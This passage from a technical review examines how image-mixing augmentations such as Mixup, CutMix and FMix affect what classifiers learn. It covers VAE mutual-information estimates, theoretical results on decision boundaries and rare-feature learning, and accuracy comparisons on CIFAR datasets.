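The slope and curvature penalties describe influences on a network during training, but not what it has learned by the end. Harris and colleagues tried to measure what models learn by training them on mixed images and estimating how much information about real images they retain. In this section, distortion means a change in that amount. Models trained on Mixup images retained less than models trained on real images, while models trained on CutMix or FMix images retained more. Harris and colleagues concluded that Mixup distorts what a model learns and that CutMix does not.

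### Mutual information and autoencoders

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If a witness always reports the toss correctly, the mutual information between report and toss is 0.69 nats. It falls to 0.37 if the witness is right 90% of the time, and to zero if the witness guesses.

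Here the two quantities are an image and a model's internal representation of it. Mutual information is awkward to define for an ordinary classifier because the features are an exact function of the image, which usually makes it infinite when pixel values are continuous. Harris and colleagues avoided this problem by using a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise to its representation.

A VAE consists of two networks and needs no labels. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code. For each number it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the VAE then draws the number at random from that bell curve. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and charges a cost for the code, which for a single number with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is

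$$\tfrac12\,(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder outputs the standard curve for every image, the divergence is zero and the number carries no information. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a divergence of 3.8 nats. The VAE therefore learns to record a detail only when it improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the added divergence.

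### The measurement

Harris and colleagues wanted to know how much information the code of a VAE trained on mixed images shares with the code of a VAE trained on real ones. They estimated it in three steps:

1. Train one VAE on real CIFAR-10 images and a second on mixed images.
2. Encode the real test images with the second VAE and average the cost of the codes. This is the upper estimate.
3. Reconstruct the test images with the first VAE, encode the reconstructions with the second, and average the cost again. This is the lower estimate.

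The estimates rely on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Let $X$ be the real image, $Z_X$ the first VAE's code, $\hat X$ the reconstruction from that code, and $Z_A$ the second VAE's code. The first code is computed from the image and the reconstruction from the first code, so

$$I(Z_A;\hat X)\;\le\; I(Z_A;Z_X)\;\le\; I(Z_A;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. At one point the paper attributes the reconstructions to the VAE trained on mixed images, but the argument needs the one trained on real images, and the caption to the results describes it that way.

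| Training images | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 74.40 | 78.05 | 0.256 |
| Mixup | 68.58 | 70.38 | 0.288 |
| CutMix | 79.46 | 83.17 | 0.254 |
| FMix | 80.28 | 83.67 | 0.255 |

The reported variation is at most 1.12 for any estimate, so the gap between Mixup and the other methods is not noise. Even Mixup's upper estimate is below the lower estimate for real images. The VAE trained on Mixup images also had a 12% higher reconstruction error than the one trained on real images.

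The results for pasting are harder to interpret. If distortion means any departure from what a model learns from real images, CutMix causes it too, because its upper estimate is 5.1 above the figure for real images, while Mixup's is 7.7 below. The additional information doesn't seem to improve reconstruction, since the reconstruction errors for CutMix, FMix and real images are equal within the margin of error.

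### The omitted term

The average cost of a code is not quite the mutual information. Harris and colleagues give the exact relation, which for real images is

$$\text{average cost} = I(Z_A;X) + D\big(p(Z_A)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The last term measures how far the pooled codes of all the images are from a standard bell curve, known as the prior. Harris and colleagues drop this term because training a VAE tends to make it small. But training does so for the images in the training set, and the second VAE is trained on mixed images and measured on real ones. The term is never negative, so the published figures are too high by an unknown amount that may differ between methods. The upper estimate is still an upper limit, but the lower estimate may no longer be a lower limit.

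A small example shows how pasting could raise the figures. Suppose each image has two pixels, with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, and we train a linear VAE whose decoder noise has variance 0.1. Trained on real images, the best such VAE encodes only what the two pixels have in common, using an average of 1.47 nats per image. Now suppose that pasting takes the two pixels from different images half the time, which halves their correlation. A VAE trained on these images also has to encode the difference between the pixels. It still encodes this difference when given real images, where the pixels hardly differ, so its average on real images rises to 2.00 nats.

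In this example, only 0.29 of the additional 0.53 nats is information about real images, and the other 0.24 comes from the omitted term. The higher figures for CutMix and FMix may likewise reflect a less efficient code, suited to images whose distant regions are unrelated.

### A missing control for contrast

Mixup images have lower contrast than real ones, and this alone could change a VAE's code. Suppose an image is a single number with a bell-curve distribution, and the decoder's noise has a quarter of the number's variance. For a linear VAE trained on real data, the average KL divergence between the code and the prior is 0.69 nats. If the VAE instead trains on unblended data with two thirds of the variance, as with Mixup at α = 1, the average on real data is 0.65 nats. This is a 7% drop, compared with 10% in the published upper estimates for Mixup.

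The VAE in this example loses information because of the lower contrast, not because two pictures are superimposed. The size and direction of the effect depend on the decoder. If the decoder's noise has a tenth of the variance, the cost rises by about 1%. Harris and colleagues do not report their VAEs' settings, so the effect in their experiment cannot be calculated.

Two controls would separate the explanations. One would train a VAE on single images with reduced contrast, and the other would train it on Mixup images with their contrast restored, as in Tokozume and colleagues' normalised mixtures. Harris and colleagues report neither. Their figures are good evidence that training on Mixup images changes what a VAE records, but they do not show that blending is the reason.

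### From autoencoders to classifiers

A VAE is trained to reproduce every pixel, while a classifier only needs the information that separates the classes. A classifier may therefore discard information that a VAE keeps, and it may not need information that a VAE discards. This makes evidence from classifiers more relevant to the claim.

Harris and colleagues also tried to measure mutual information in a classifier, the convolutional network VGG-11. Their estimator trains an additional network to tell whether features came from a given image or a different one. The more easily it can do this, the higher the mutual information. The early layers showed no clear difference between training methods. In the later layers, training with mixed images seemed to reduce the information about the input, most of all with CutMix. The VAE results would suggest the opposite for CutMix. Harris and colleagues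 doubted that the classifier result was reproducible, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support applying the VAE ranking to classifiers.

Harris and colleagues' other evidence, a set of Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-10 images, fits better but is weak. Grad-CAM maps which parts of an image contribute most to a prediction. It weights each activation map in one layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds the weighted maps together. Harris and colleagues interpret the results as showing that Mixup leads a network to rely on general features and FMix leads it to rely on more specific ones. But they show only a few examples, and a map of the important regions does not show how specific the features in them are.

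They also varied α on CIFAR-10. When a large α made the mixing strong, accuracy fell for Mixup but held up for CutMix and FMix. A large α makes the soft labels more even for all three methods, so the labels alone are unlikely to explain the difference. When the two images have nearly equal shares, blending probably makes them harder to learn from than pasting does.

### Adversarial attacks

Harris and colleagues tried several adversarial attacks on trained classifiers. Mixup helped against uniform noise, which adds random values to the pixels, and against DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just far enough to cross it. The researchers argue that both attacks produce images similar to Mixup's, so training with Mixup prepares a network for them. But Mixup did not help in the worst case, where a network has to withstand all the attacks.

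This can be consistent with the theorem by Zhang, Deng and colleagues that a low Mixup loss implies some resistance to attack. The theorem may cover only very small changes to an image, so it can hold for a classifier that fails on almost every test image under a moderately strong attack. The experiments suggest that the protection it guarantees is too limited to matter against a varied set of attacks.

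Familiarity can also affect other tests that use altered images. *Data Matters* (Marcu, 2023) examines a test that shuffles patches of an image, which is meant to show whether a network relies on overall shape. The test's premise is that shuffling only removes information, but the new edges between patches can resemble features of some class. Marcu's "data interference" index is high when the errors added by shuffling fall consistently into one class. On CIFAR-10, it was between 2.4 and 2.9 for networks trained with Mixup or without mixing, 0.59 with FMix and 0.31 with CutMix.

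This may be because pasting shows the network many sharp edges unrelated to any class, so it learns to ignore them. If so, pasting changes what a classifier learns, in this case usefully. A drop in accuracy on altered images would then be poor evidence about distortion unless the alteration is equally unfamiliar to every network compared.

### The compression argument

Harris and colleagues use their results to explain why Mixup improves generalisation even though it distorts what a model learns. The argument runs as follows:

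1. Mixup reduces the information that a model retains about real images, which they call compression.
2. The lost information is mostly detail specific to individual images.
3. A model without such detail cannot easily memorise its training images, so it has to rely on general features, which also work on new images.

The first premise rests mainly on the VAE figures, which have the problems described above. Later work on classifiers gives some reason to doubt it. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, who also co-wrote the FMix paper, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe the features. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 7.8 with standard training and 9.1 with Mixup, and the Mixup network was also more accurate. The difference on CIFAR-100 was in the same direction but within the margin of error. Features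 can vary in more directions and still carry less information about the image, but we would expect a network that simply compressed its input more to have a lower dimension.

For the second premise, Harris and colleagues draw on He and colleagues' distinction between major and minor features, and treat minor features as those specific to particular images. The VAE experiment can't test this because it measures only how much information is lost, not which information. In the contrast example, a VAE with several numbers to record would first drop the ones that vary least. These numbers may describe fine details of individual images, but they may equally describe small features that distinguish one class from another.

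The third premise comes from Tishby and Zaslavsky's information bottleneck theory, which holds that deep networks gradually discard information about their input while preserving information about the label. The theory is disputed. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that whether a network appeared to compress its input depended on its activation function, and that networks could generalise well without compressing.

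If we accept the VAE figures, CutMix and FMix are counterexamples to any general rule that better generalisation needs more compression. Harris and colleagues do not claim such a rule. They propose that pasting instead works by providing so many different images that the network cannot memorise them all. They support this with the finding that alternating Mixup with FMix gave slightly better accuracy than either alone. That result suggests the two methods have different effects, but it does not suggest that compression is one of them.

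### How FMix makes its masks

If pasting works by adding variety without changing the content of small regions, a wider range of mask shapes should improve it. CutMix uses only rectangular masks, and Harris and colleagues thought a network could easily learn about such regular edges. They wanted masks with far more possible shapes that still took neighbouring pixels mostly from the same image.

FMix builds its masks from random waves. The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of waves, where low frequencies correspond to broad light and dark areas and high frequencies to fine detail. The procedure is:

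1. Draw a random strength and position for a wave at each frequency, using complex numbers whose two parts are independent bell-curve noise.
2. Divide each one by its frequency raised to the power δ, which weakens the fine detail.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and keep the real part, which gives a smooth, cloudy grey image.
4. Set the brightest share λ of the pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

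With δ = 3, the setting Harris and colleagues use, doubling a wave's frequency divides its strength by eight. The grey image then has a few large bright areas, and the mask consists of large, irregular blobs. With δ = 0, every frequency is equally strong and the mask consists of scattered, isolated pixels. For a 32 × 32 image and λ = 0.3, the procedure sets the 307 brightest pixels to 1. The mask therefore always matches λ to within one pixel, whereas CutMix often has to reset λ because part of its box falls outside the image.

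Harris and colleagues expected less distortion for two reasons. Most small filters would still cover part of only one image, as they do with CutMix, and there would be more possible edge shapes than a network has the capacity to learn, so it would have to treat them as noise. They also tried masks with softened edges, where a band of grey pixels blends the two images. This did not improve image classification and occasionally made training worse, so sharp edges don't seem to be the main problem with pasting.

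The VAE estimates for FMix and CutMix are too close to show that FMix distorts less. The upper estimates are 83.67 for FMix and 83.17 for CutMix, each with a variation of more than 0.7, and the lower estimates are just as close. FMix was usually more accurate than CutMix in Harris and colleagues' benchmarks, but this measure of distortion does not explain why.

### Does less distortion mean better training?

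In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021), Marcu and Prügel-Bennett questioned the assumption that the artefacts of mixing harm training. They objected to judging an augmentation by the size of the shift it causes, including in the argument that pasting works because it preserves the data distribution. They did not repeat the VAE measurement. On CIFAR-10, FMix had lower affinity than Mixup, which makes it the more distorting of the two by that measure, contrary to the VAE ranking. FMix still produced the more accurate classifier.

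They also mixed images from two different datasets, using only the label of the first image. A network learning to classify CIFAR-10, for example, trained on CIFAR-10 images mixed with CIFAR-100 images or with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset to classify | Source of second image | Mixup | FMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
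| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 66.4 | 74.5 |

Mixing the two CIFAR datasets slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on CIFAR-100. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett argue that the shift is equally large in both directions, so its size cannot explain the opposite results. Whether the shifts are equal depends on how they are measured, since partners from a dataset with ten classes vary less than partners from one with a hundred. The gains on CIFAR-10 are also small, and the comparison is with a weaker form of mixing than usual. Harris and colleagues had found that using one label at a time lowered FMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point, although the expected loss is the same.

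The two kinds of mixing differ more clearly when the added pictures are of clothing. Pasting them into CIFAR-10 images with FMix raised accuracy by 0.7 points, while blending them in with Mixup lowered it by 1.9. On CIFAR-100, both methods lowered accuracy, Mixup by 8.3 points and FMix by only 1.3. A classifier can apparently learn to ignore an unrelated picture more easily when it is confined to a region than when it is spread over the whole image. These results from classifiers on real test images support Harris and colleagues' view that blending and pasting affect learning differently.

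A model can retain all its information about real images and still place the boundary between classes differently, so this measure cannot rule out that pasting distorts the learned function. *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* proves that pasting can move the best boundary.

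## Whether mixing moves the best decision boundary and which features are learned

A decision boundary separates the images that a classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. Mixing distorts this boundary if the best classifier for the mixed data has a different boundary from the Bayes-optimal classifier. Even unlimited training on mixtures would then miss the lowest possible error. In a simple setting where the best boundary has a known formula, Mixup leaves the boundary in place, but pasting patches between images, as CutMix does, can move it. Research on which features a network learns reaches more favorable conclusions about pasting, largely because it makes different assumptions about where the evidence for a class lies.

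### Two bell-shaped classes

*Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, by Oh and Yun (2023), studies two equally common classes and treats each image as a list of pixel values. Each class forms a Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud, one with mean $\mu$ and the other with mean $-\mu$, and both clouds have covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$. The number $\kappa$ measures separability, since the clouds shrink and overlap less as it grows.

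The linear classifier predicts the first class if the score $w^\top x$ is positive, so only the direction of $w$ affects its predictions. The Bayes-optimal direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This usually differs from $\mu$, the direction from one class mean to the other, because the best classifier gives noisy pixels less weight and uses correlations between pixels to cancel noise.

Oh and Yun use the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. They prove where each method's expected loss has its minimum and how many training examples it takes to get close to that minimum.

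| Training | Direction of the optimum | Examples needed as κ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Bayes-optimal | Exponentially many |
| Mixup | Bayes-optimal | In proportion to κ², at most |
| Random masks | Can be wrong | No growth |

With standard training, more separable classes are easier to classify, but the best boundary between them is harder to find. When $\kappa$ is large, nearly all the images lie close to $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and many boundaries separate them perfectly. Gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, whose direction is close to $\mu$ rather than $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Only images near the boundary could correct this, and they are extremely rare. Oh and Yun call this the curse of separability.

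Mixup blends images from opposite classes, which puts training points in the gap near the boundary. Its soft labels also penalise large scores, so the length of the optimal $w$ stays bounded, whereas with standard training it grows in proportion to $\kappa$.

The theorem for Mixup also holds when the images and labels are mixed with different weights, as long as the same image gets the larger weight in both.

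The curse concerns the direction of the boundary, and a wrong direction may reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose $\mu = (1, 1)$, the second pixel has four times the noise variance of the first, and $\kappa = 12$. The optimal direction is (1, 0.25), which has an error rate of 0.005%. The direction $\mu$, which standard training approaches when data are scarce, has an error rate of 0.1%, 18 times as high before rounding.

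### A least-squares illustration

A calculation with two pixels shows how masks can move the boundary. It is an illustration rather than an example from Oh and Yun, and it replaces the logistic loss with squared error so that the optimum has a formula. Let

$$\mu = (1, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \kappa = 1.$$

The second pixel has the same average in both classes, so on its own it gives no information about the class. But it shares noise with the first pixel, so subtracting half its value from the first pixel cancels some of that noise. The Bayes-optimal direction is therefore $(1, -0.5)$, with an error rate of 12.4%.

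With labels of 1 and −1, least squares multiplies the inverse covariance of the images by their covariance with the labels. The difference between the class means adds 1 to the variance of the first pixel, so the covariance of the real images is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the covariance with the labels is $(1, 0)$. The result again points along $(1, -0.5)$. Mixup with a uniform mixing weight multiplies every one of these numbers by 2/3, as the earlier covariance calculation implies, and the factors cancel. The direction stays the same.

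Now choose the source of each pixel independently, taking the first image with probability $\lambda$. Each pixel keeps its variance, but the two pixels come from the same image only two thirds of the time. The covariance of the images becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the optimum points along $(1, -1/3)$. Subtracting the second pixel helps less on the mixed images, because in a third of them its noise has nothing to do with the noise in the first. The direction turns by about 8 degrees and the error rate on real images rises to 12.8%.

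CutMix's box raises the error rate less than independent masks do when the pixels are close together. If the mask multiplies the covariance of two pixels by $f$, the optimal direction is $(1, -f/2)$. For neighbours at the centre of a 32 × 32 image, $f$ is 0.96, so the direction turns by about one degree and the error rate stays at 12.4%. For pixels at opposite ends of the middle row, $f$ is 0.5, the direction turns by about 13 degrees and the error rate rises to 13.4%.

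### The masking theorem

Oh and Yun's theorem concerns highly separable classes. It assumes that the masks can produce mixtures pointing in every direction, which for CutMix requires the class means to differ at every pixel, unlike in the illustration above. Under this assumption, the optimum for masked data approaches a fixed direction that does not depend on $\Sigma$ as $\kappa$ grows. The Bayes-optimal direction does depend on $\Sigma$, so the two generally differ.

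The case $\mu = (1, 1)$ shows why. When $\kappa$ is large, every Mixup image lies close to the line through $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Changing $w$ at right angles to that line barely affects the loss, so the small amount of noise determines the direction of $w$, which ends up Bayes-optimal. Pasting can combine the first pixel of one class with the second pixel of the other, giving an image near $(1, -1)$. The soft label fixes the score there, which determines the remaining part of $w$ with almost no influence from the noise. Masks also need so few examples because the loss responds strongly to a change of $w$ in any direction, which makes its minimum easy to locate.

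In the earlier example with a noisier second pixel, the best classifier gives that pixel a quarter of the first pixel's weight. Under squared error and independent masks, its relative weight is 0.31 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.63 at $\kappa = 12$, and it tends to 1 as $\kappa$ grows. At $\kappa = 12$ the error rate is 0.02%, compared with 0.005% for the best classifier and 0.1% for the direction $\mu$. Training toward a distorted optimum that is easy to reach can therefore give a more accurate classifier than training toward the correct one, if the correct one would take far more data to find.

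### Experiments on boundaries

Oh and Yun tested the theory on ten-dimensional Gaussian data, with 500 training examples and 500 repetitions. At $\kappa = 0.5$, standard training and Mixup both found nearly the optimal direction. At $\kappa = 2$, only Mixup did. Independent pixel masks led to a clearly wrong direction in both cases, although the theorem guarantees this only for large $\kappa$.

They also trained a small neural network on points in a plane, where the best boundary was a wave. When the classes were well separated, standard training drew an almost straight line. Mixup recovered the wave but slightly flattened it, and random masks distorted it more. The finding that Mixup leaves the best boundary unchanged therefore applies to the symmetric Gaussian setting with a linear classifier. Mixup causes some distortion when boundaries are curved, and with three points on a line it could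 even reverse a class.

The Bayes-optimal boundary for CIFAR-10 is unknown, so Oh and Yun instead measured how far they had to alter an image before a VGG19 or a ResNet-18 changed its prediction. The distances were generally longest with Mixup, intermediate with CutMix and shortest with standard training. They attribute CutMix's intermediate distances to a combination of distortion and low data requirements. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because a greater distance does not mean that the boundary is better placed.

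This is consistent with Harris and colleagues' finding that an autoencoder trained on CutMix images keeps its information about real images. They compared that autoencoder with one trained on real photographs, whereas Oh and Yun compare a linear classifier with the best possible one on Gaussian data. In the two-pixel illustration, a representation that stored both pixels exactly would lose nothing, but a classifier trained on the masked images would still give the second pixel the wrong weight.

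Oh and Yun do not think their theorem conflicts with CutMix's success either. They suggest that on photographs the distortion may be small or even useful, for example if pasting brings together helpful features that rarely occur in the same image. Their later work on CutMix uses data made of patches instead of the Gaussian clouds.

### Common and rare features

Cats in photographs often show their faces and less often show only their tails. A network that learns only faces will fail on the remaining pictures. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, by Oh and Yun (2024), models this with images made of at least eight patches, each a list of numbers:

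- One patch contains a feature that identifies the class. The feature may be common, rare or extremely rare.
- Another patch contains strong random noise, along with a faint trace of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- All the other patches contain weaker background noise.

The network has two layers and one trainable unit per class. Its score is the sum of the patches' contributions, so it never has to compare patches.

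A network can fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. It learns a feature faster when more images contain it. Each noise patch occurs only once, so how fast the network memorises it depends on the strength of the noise. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and noise levels so that the order from fastest to slowest is common features, strong noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features.

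Standard training learns the common features first, then fits the images with rarer features by memorising their strong noise. Once the model classifies those images correctly, their gradients become too small for it to learn the rarer features. A new image with a rare feature has different noise, so the prediction depends on the faint trace of a common feature and is right half the time.

Cutout blanks some patches at random. When it removes the strong noise, the network has to fit the image from the feature and the background noise, and it learns rare features faster than background noise. It still doesn't learn extremely rare features, because there are too many background patches for Cutout to blank them all.

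Oh and Yun prove that all three methods classify the training images perfectly but differ on new ones. If $\rho_R$ and $\rho_E$ are the shares of images with rare and extremely rare features, the test accuracies are approximately

$$\text{standard: } 1 - \tfrac12(\rho_R + \rho_E), \qquad \text{Cutout: } 1 - \tfrac12\rho_E, \qquad \text{CutMix: } 1.$$

With shares of 15% and 5%, this gives accuracies of 90%, 97.5% and nearly 100%. The proof for CutMix guarantees this accuracy at some point during training, while the other two results hold from a certain point until the end of the training period analyzed.

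### Why CutMix learns features evenly

CutMix sets the label by area, so a mixture with three cat patches out of eight is labelled 3/8 cat whether or not those patches include the cat's face. If the face contributed most of the score, these mixtures would have very different scores depending on whether they included it. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, this variation raises the average loss. Oh and Yun prove that at the minimum of the average loss, every patch of every training image in a class contributes the same amount to the score.

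Rare features get the same share as common ones, which explains the high accuracy, but noise gets that share too. With eight patches and balanced classes, minimising the loss numerically makes each patch contribute about 0.46 to the score. A whole training image then scores about 3.7, which corresponds to a 98% probability for the correct class. On a new image the network recognises the feature but none of the noise, so the score is about 0.46 and the probability 61%. In this model, CutMix therefore classifies nearly every new image correctly, but with much less confidence than on its training images.

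Oh and Yun acknowledge that memorising noise could hurt in practice, and suggest that methods such as PuzzleMix, which account for where the informative patches are, might reduce it.

The pasted patches in this model can come from anywhere in the image and do not have to form a box. This does no harm because each feature fits inside a single patch. In Oh and Yun's 2023 model, the best classifier depended on the relation between pixels, which masks break. Oh and Yun therefore reach opposite conclusions about pasting in their two papers without contradicting themselves.

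### Tests of the CutMix account

In simulations with three patches and 300 images, standard training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all the features almost equally. These settings did not meet the theorems' technical conditions, so the pattern does not require those conditions to hold exactly. Networks with ten units per class gave the same result.

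On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 95.16% accuracy with standard training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. To find out which images each method got right, Oh and Yun trained on a tenth of the training images and tested on the rest. They then averaged the C-scores of the images each method misclassified. The C-score is a published measure of how regular an image is, and images that are hard to classify get low scores. The average was 0.687 for standard training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix.

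They read this as evidence that CutMix learns rarer features, such as those of unusually coloured frogs. But the differences are small, and any improvement in accuracy would tend to produce them. As a classifier improves, it usually corrects its easier mistakes first, so its remaining mistakes are harder on average. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would be a stronger test.

### How Mixup learns rare features

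Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, had already studied Mixup on similar data, with one common and one rare feature per class. They prove that standard training has an error rate of at least $\rho/2.01$, where $\rho$ is the share of images with a rare feature. With Mixup, they prove that the error rate is almost zero at some point in training. Their network squares each unit's response to a patch, and they fix the mixing weight at a single value between one half and one.

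The mechanism differs from CutMix's. Let $v$ be the common feature of a class and $v'$ its rare one, and suppose a unit has weight $a$ on $v$ and $b$ on $v'$. Early in training, $a$ grows quickly and $b$ stays close to zero. In a network of this kind, the update from a patch is proportional to the unit's response to it:

- A patch that contains only $v'$ changes $b$ by an amount proportional to $b$, which is tiny.
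- A blended patch $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'$ changes $b$ by an amount proportional to $(1-\lambda)\,(\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b)$, which is large as soon as $a$ is.

With $\lambda = 0.7$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.001$, these amounts are 0.001 and 0.21. Only a small fraction of mixtures put the two features in the same patch, but these are enough for the network to learn the rare feature through its association with the common one. Early in training, blending $v'$ with the common feature of the other class teaches the network little of the wrong association, because the effects of the two orderings of such a pair have opposite signs and roughly cancel.

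Zou and colleagues conclude that most of Mixup's benefit comes early in training, and that switching it off later should not erase the rare features. In a simulation, switching it off halfway left the rare features intact and strengthened the common ones. On CIFAR-10, stopping Mixup at iteration 150 of 200 gave higher accuracy than using it throughout for all four networks tested. The simpler networks, LeNet and VGG16, gained the most. He and colleagues also found gains from finishing training on clean images, but removing label errors could explain both results.

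Oh and Yun argue that the benefit of CutMix comes late, as training approaches the even solution. If so, switching to clean images early should reduce the benefit of CutMix more than that of Mixup. Neither paper tests this prediction.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues used different weights for the images and the labels, for example 0.7 and 0.8, or two numbers drawn independently between one half and one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar to ordinary Mixup or better, which casts doubt on the common explanation that Mixup works by making a network linear between training images. The result need not contradict Carratino and colleagues' view that the link between image noise and label noise is important. Much of that link remained, because both weights still favoured the same image and the label still moved towards the partner's class. The weights also satisfy the condition in Oh and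 Yun's theorem on the best boundary.

### Several features in one image

A class may also have several features that appear together, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft. A network that learns only the nose does well only when the nose is visible. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) analyses classes with two such features. Standard training can learn only one of them, whereas Midpoint Mixup, which always blends two images equally, learns both. Zou and colleagues note that this analysis leaves out random noise. It therefore covers competition between two features, rather than the competition between a rare feature and memorisation that they study.

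*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, by Li, Pan and colleagues, attributes the benefits of augmentation differently, based on a three-layer network with many classes. They argue that removing part of an image teaches the network both features, because it sometimes has to classify the image without one of them. Mixing in another image weakens the features and adds distracting ones, which teaches the network to tolerate noise. Cutout has the first effect, Mixup the second, and CutMix both. The Midpoint Mixup analysis suggests that blending can also encourage diverse features, so the benefits credited to Mixup depend on how the theory represents a blend.

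### When Mixup prefers the wrong feature

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) describe a case where Mixup hurts in *For Better or For Worse?*. They divide the pixels into a low-variance feature, which is nearly the same in all images of a class, and a high-variance feature, which varies more but separates the classes by a wider margin. For example, the low-variance feature might be a fixed background and the high-variance feature might be the object.

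For linear classifiers, standard training with a penalty on large weights provably puts at least half of the squared weight on the high-variance feature. With label smoothing or Mixup, the weight on that feature shrinks towards zero as the other feature varies less. The Mixup result holds for any symmetric distribution of the mixing weight $\lambda$, except one where $\lambda$ is always 0 or 1.

This is because a soft label has a best score, and scores above or below it both raise the loss. Suppose label smoothing sets the target for the correct class at 90%, which requires a score of 2.2. The low-variance feature is always 0.1, and the high-variance one is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Both features have the opposite sign in the other class. A weight of 22 on the low-variance feature gives every image exactly the right score, and the loss is 0.325, the lowest possible. The best weight on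 the high-variance feature alone is about 1, which gives scores of about 1 and 3 and an average loss of 0.381. With one-hot labels, higher scores always lower the loss, so the variation matters less, and a penalty on large weights counts heavily against a weight of 22.

To test this, Chidambaram and Ge trained linear classifiers to distinguish two CIFAR classes, such as aeroplanes and cars. They set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, in the training images only. Test error was high at every setting of Mixup and label smoothing, and much lower with any positive weight penalty. Their weights showed that the Mixup classifiers relied heavily on the planted pixel. The result was the same for a two-layer network trained on MNIST digits with a faint background colour for each class and tested with the colours swapped.

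Mixup preserves this kind of shortcut unusually well. When it combines two images of different classes, the planted pixel becomes $0.1(2\lambda - 1)$, up to sign, so its value reveals the soft label exactly. After CutMix, the pixel is still 0.1 or −0.1 and shows only which image supplied that corner. CutMix should therefore push a classifier to rely more on other features, though Chidambaram and Ge did not test this. It would offer less protection against coloured backgrounds, because the area of each colour reveals the label.

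The experiments provide less evidence about how people normally train networks, because people usually combine Mixup with a weight penalty and the sweeps varied one method at a time. The Mixup sweep included α = 0, which is standard training without a weight penalty, and the reported error was high there too. Part of the contrast between the sweeps therefore comes from the benefit of the penalty rather than from harm by Mixup.

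Chidambaram and Ge see no conflict with the results on rare features. In Zou and colleagues' data, the common and rare features each look the same every time they appear, while the noise varies, so a preference for low variance favours both features over the noise. This preference helps when the constant pattern is the object but hurts when it is an accidental background.

### What could carry over to deep networks

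The theories disagree mostly because each builds a different kind of evidence into its images.

| Work | Where the class evidence lies | Classifier | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Yun (2023) | In all pixels jointly, including shared noise | Linear | Mixup, random masks |
| Zou and colleagues | In one patch | Two layers | Mixup, fixed λ |
| Oh and Yun (2024) | In one patch | Two layers, one unit per class | CutMix, random patches |
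| Chidambaram and Ge | In constant and variable pixels | Linear | Mixup, any symmetric λ |

Photographs contain all these kinds of evidence at once. Pasting should help where the evidence fits in a small region, such as a wheel or an ear, and may move the boundary where a class depends on layout. A score that only adds up patches leaves out the layers of a deep network that combine distant regions, and those are the layers where pasting would cause harm.

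The exact sample sizes and exactly even contributions are unlikely to hold in a deep network, since both depend on the particular data and on at least nearly minimising the loss. The effects that produce them are more general. Area labels penalise any network whose output depends heavily on one small part of an object, because the box sometimes removes that part while hardly changing the label. Chidambaram and Ge also prove that for any classifier, however deep, the Mixup loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the classifier's outputs among mixtures with the same two classes and the same λ. This does not determine which features a network will use, because it can produce steady outputs either by recognising the object reliably or by using the background, and which is easier depends on the training images.

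## Effects on test accuracy

Accuracy comparisons are most useful when one research group trains with every method under the same settings, because the network, the length of training and the other augmentations can matter more than the choice between Mixup and CutMix. Most such comparisons show only that a method works. Testing whether distortion causes the gain requires changing how the images or labels are distorted while keeping the rest of the training the same.

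### Small images

Harris and colleagues ran all three kinds of training on several small-image datasets, with five runs per setting. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 94.63 ± 0.21 | 95.66 ± 0.11 | 96.00 ± 0.07 |
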